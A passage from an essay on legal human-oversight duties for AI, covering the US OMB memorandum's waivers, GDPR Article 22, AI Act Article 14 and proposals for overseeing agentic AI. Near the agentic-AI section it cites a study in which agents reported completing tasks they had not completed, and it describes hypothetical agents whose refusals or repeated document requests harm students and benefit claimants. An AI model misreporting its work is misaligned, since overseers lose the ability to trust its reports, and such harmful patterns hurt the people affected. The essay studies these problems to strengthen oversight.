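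The officer may not delegate the power to grant waivers, and must confirm each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. But the same memorandum tells the officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals, which makes it awkward to refuse a waiver. Some agencies have set a stricter standard. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traces the waiver process to the Biden administration's earlier memorandum.

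The memorandum exempts the intelligence agencies, as well as pilot programmes of limited scale and duration that the chief AI officer certifies. It also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot enforce it in court merely because an agency kept using a system it should have switched off.

#### What agencies have reported

Reports since the deadline suggest uneven compliance. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*). The Labor and State Departments, NASA and three others had met the requirements. Other agencies had steps left to complete or had reclassified their systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

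If an agency reclassifies a system as not high-impact, it no longer has to comply with the requirements for high-impact systems and can keep the system running. FedScoop reports that the Department of Energy reclassified two deployed systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, in this way. That decision may well be correct, because a general office assistant need not be a principal basis for decisions about anyone. But an agency that cannot oversee a system has an obvious reason to prefer reclassification to the alternatives, and the agency itself makes the first judgement about whether the system is high-impact.

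AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* compiles what 41 agencies have published about 3,611 systems, of which 445, or about one in eight, are high-impact. On each of the required safeguards, roughly seven in ten agencies stated nothing. An agency may have a safeguard that it did not report, so outsiders cannot tell from these gaps which systems lack oversight or which ones the agencies should have discontinued. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to report information about their waivers, but it is unclear how many they have granted.

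### From impossible oversight to unlawful use

Neither rule applies to a private lender or employer. Anyone who thinks that such an organisation must give up a system nobody can oversee has to infer it from more general duties:

1. An organisation may use a system only if people can oversee it effectively.
2. Nobody can oversee this system effectively.
3. The organisation may not use this system.

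The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Whether oversight is impossible depends on the obstacle. If the model is opaque, reviewers may be unable to assess its decisions however much time they have. Speed is often a choice, since a lender could hold its refusals for a day while officers read the files. A shortage of staff is usually a choice too. If a company's employees can properly review 200 cases a day but it runs 2,000 through the software, the argument supports cutting the number to 200 or hiring more people, but not banning the software.

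#### Article 22 and the employer with too many applications

Article 22 of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision to take effect without prior human review if the contract, law or consent exception applies. If no exception applies, the decision is unlawful, even when no one is available to review it.

Under the contract exception, the impossibility of human review can support the case for automation. When an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post, being unable to review every application beforehand helps make the automation lawful.

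Such an employer must still provide human intervention to applicants who request it. Suppose its software rejects 20,000 applicants and 3% of them ask for a review. At 15 minutes each, the 600 reviews would take one recruiter 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. The recruiter can do these reviews even if the model is opaque, by reading each application and making a new decision without knowing how the software reached its result. But if the employer has nobody to do the reviews, it cannot provide a safeguard that the exception requires, so it cannot rely on the exception.

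Opacity is a greater obstacle to explaining a decision than to having a person reconsider it. The Court of Justice requires an explanation even if the system is complex, and the Dutch authority doubts in its draft guidance that any current technique can provide one for an opaque model. Under the GDPR, a company may therefore have to give up such a model because nobody can explain its decisions, even if the company has enough recruiters to reconsider all of them.

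#### Article 14 and the meaning of proportionate

The argument is stronger under the AI Act, because Article 14 requires effective oversight of every high-risk system. But the measures need only be proportionate. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that Article 14(3) ties oversight to a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so whether a system breaches the article depends on the individual case.

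Little oversight does not seem proportionate merely because little is possible, since none of the three factors is about how difficult or expensive oversight would be. A low risk can justify a lighter check, but a system that acts more independently would normally need a stronger one. Recruitment software that could favour one group for months without anyone being able to notice would fail the test of effectiveness, whatever the cost of improving it.

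Article 14 requires more than an off switch, because the overseer must also be able to detect faults and unexpected results. The vendor could also reply that somebody can always switch the system off, but that is true of almost any software, and an off switch is of little use to an overseer who cannot tell when to use it. The original argument therefore holds for a high-risk system whose serious faults nobody could detect in time to act. A regulator would still have to prove that oversight was impossible, and the Act offers no measure of effectiveness to help it do so.

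### AI agents that take many steps without approval

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal, such as searching records and sending messages, without asking permission for each one. Baum and colleagues argue that checking every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns afterwards can come too late to prevent harm.

One example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to that pattern, but she could not have detected it from any single refusal.

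Baum and colleagues propose that the person responsible set the terms of oversight in advance in a "normative agenda". It states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, and the values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case. It also lists the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to a person, such as uncertainty or high stakes. Afterwards, the responsible person reviews what the agent did, revises the agenda and starts the next round. The research leader might add that the agent must not decline a student without asking her.

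For this to work, the software must be able to represent reasons and exceptions, not just a list of fixed rules. It must also reliably adopt each revision and keep records that a person can realistically read. Baum and colleagues match these three conditions to four of the five abilities in Article 14(4), but match none to the remaining one, awareness of automation bias. This gap is significant because the overseer may have to rely on the agent's own account of its work. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed.

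#### Whether oversight set in advance would be lawful

Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to process 500 claims a day. The agent takes about 40 steps on each claim, such as requesting documents and checking registers, or 20,000 a day. At 30 seconds a step, approving them all would take 167 hours, the full working day of 21 officers. If the agent must instead hand over every claim it proposes to refuse, and there are 25 a day, one officer can spend 15 minutes on each and finish in just over six hours.

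The refusals would still fall under Article 22 if the agenda were the only human involvement, because officials wrote it before the claims existed and the British regulator does not count work on building a system as involvement in its decisions. The officer's review could take the refusals outside Article 22, provided she can check the original evidence as well as the file the agent prepared. If the agent missed a payslip at the twelfth of its 40 steps, a summary of the other 39 will not help her find the mistake.

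She will also miss harm that never becomes a proposed refusal. The agent might ask some claimants for documents so many times that they give up. No single request has a significant effect, but together they can cost someone the benefit. Article 22 would cover this only if courts considered the requests together, as Mike suggests for platform work. The office could make the agenda cover these cases by requiring the agent to hand over any claim after a second request.

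Under Article 14, such an agenda could be an important part of effective oversight if it reliably brings in a person who can still prevent the harm. Baum and colleagues consider their proposal compatible with the article at first sight, and expect both the provider and the deployer to have duties under it. They leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification, which would make the deployer a provider. Their account covers only one person supervising agents, so it would have to be extended to set out who is responsible for what when an office, a bank or several officials share the task.

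If the office is in France, the French ruling would also require it to approve any changes the agent makes to its own rules before the agent could decide alone. The agent may be making such changes if it keeps notes on earlier claims and uses them to change how it judges later ones. The proposal's rounds of inspection and revision could provide this approval, but only if the agent cannot adopt a change between rounds.

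Baum and colleagues think that the agents now in use probably do not meet their conditions, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents do. This is a moral conclusion, and they do not claim that going ahead would necessarily breach Article 14. Whether going ahead is lawful seems to depend on the use, and an agent that can refuse a benefit without passing the case to a person would be the hardest to use lawfully.

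### Proving that oversight works before using a system

Under all these rules, someone has to show that oversight has failed, usually after the fact. Green's proposal would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

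The US memorandum requires less. Agencies must test the AI, train and assess its operators, and have someone who did not develop the system review the impact assessment. But the reviewer works for the same agency, and the memorandum does not expressly require a trial of whether operators catch the system's errors. Under Green's proposal, an agency could not start using the system without evidence that operators catch its errors. That requirement would make the argument from impossible oversight much easier to apply, because nobody would have to prove that oversight is impossible.

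One objection is that human decision-makers face no such test. A benefits office can let its caseworkers refuse claims without first proving that they decide accurately, and the review of court judgments in Los Angeles found that people make many mistakes without any software. If the office has to prove that its new process works but not that its old one does, it may keep the old one even if it is worse.

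Caseworkers face other controls, including training, supervision and appeals. Their mistakes also vary more than a program's, since one fault in a program can affect every claimant in the same position on the same day. An agency that defends its software by citing a human check is making a factual claim about that check, so it seems fair to ask for evidence.

The objection does show that the test should compare the new process with the old one. Suppose caseworkers alone decide 8% of claims wrongly, and software with a reviewer decides 6% wrongly. The reviewer might catch only a fifth of the software's errors, which looks like failure, but the new process would still make 20 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. The agency should also report whom the remaining errors affect, because the new process could make fewer errors overall and still wrongly refuse more people who depend on the benefit.

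To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference between 8% and 6% at the usual level of statistical confidence, such a comparison would need about 2,550 claims decided each way, or 5,100 in all. At 15 minutes per claim, a specialist would need nearly 1,300 hours to establish the correct answers. A national benefits agency could afford this, but a small town probably could not, unless several towns using the same software shared one trial. Those towns would also have to staff their reviews as the trial did, because a result from officers with 15 minutes per file is weak evidence of how officers with two minutes would perform.
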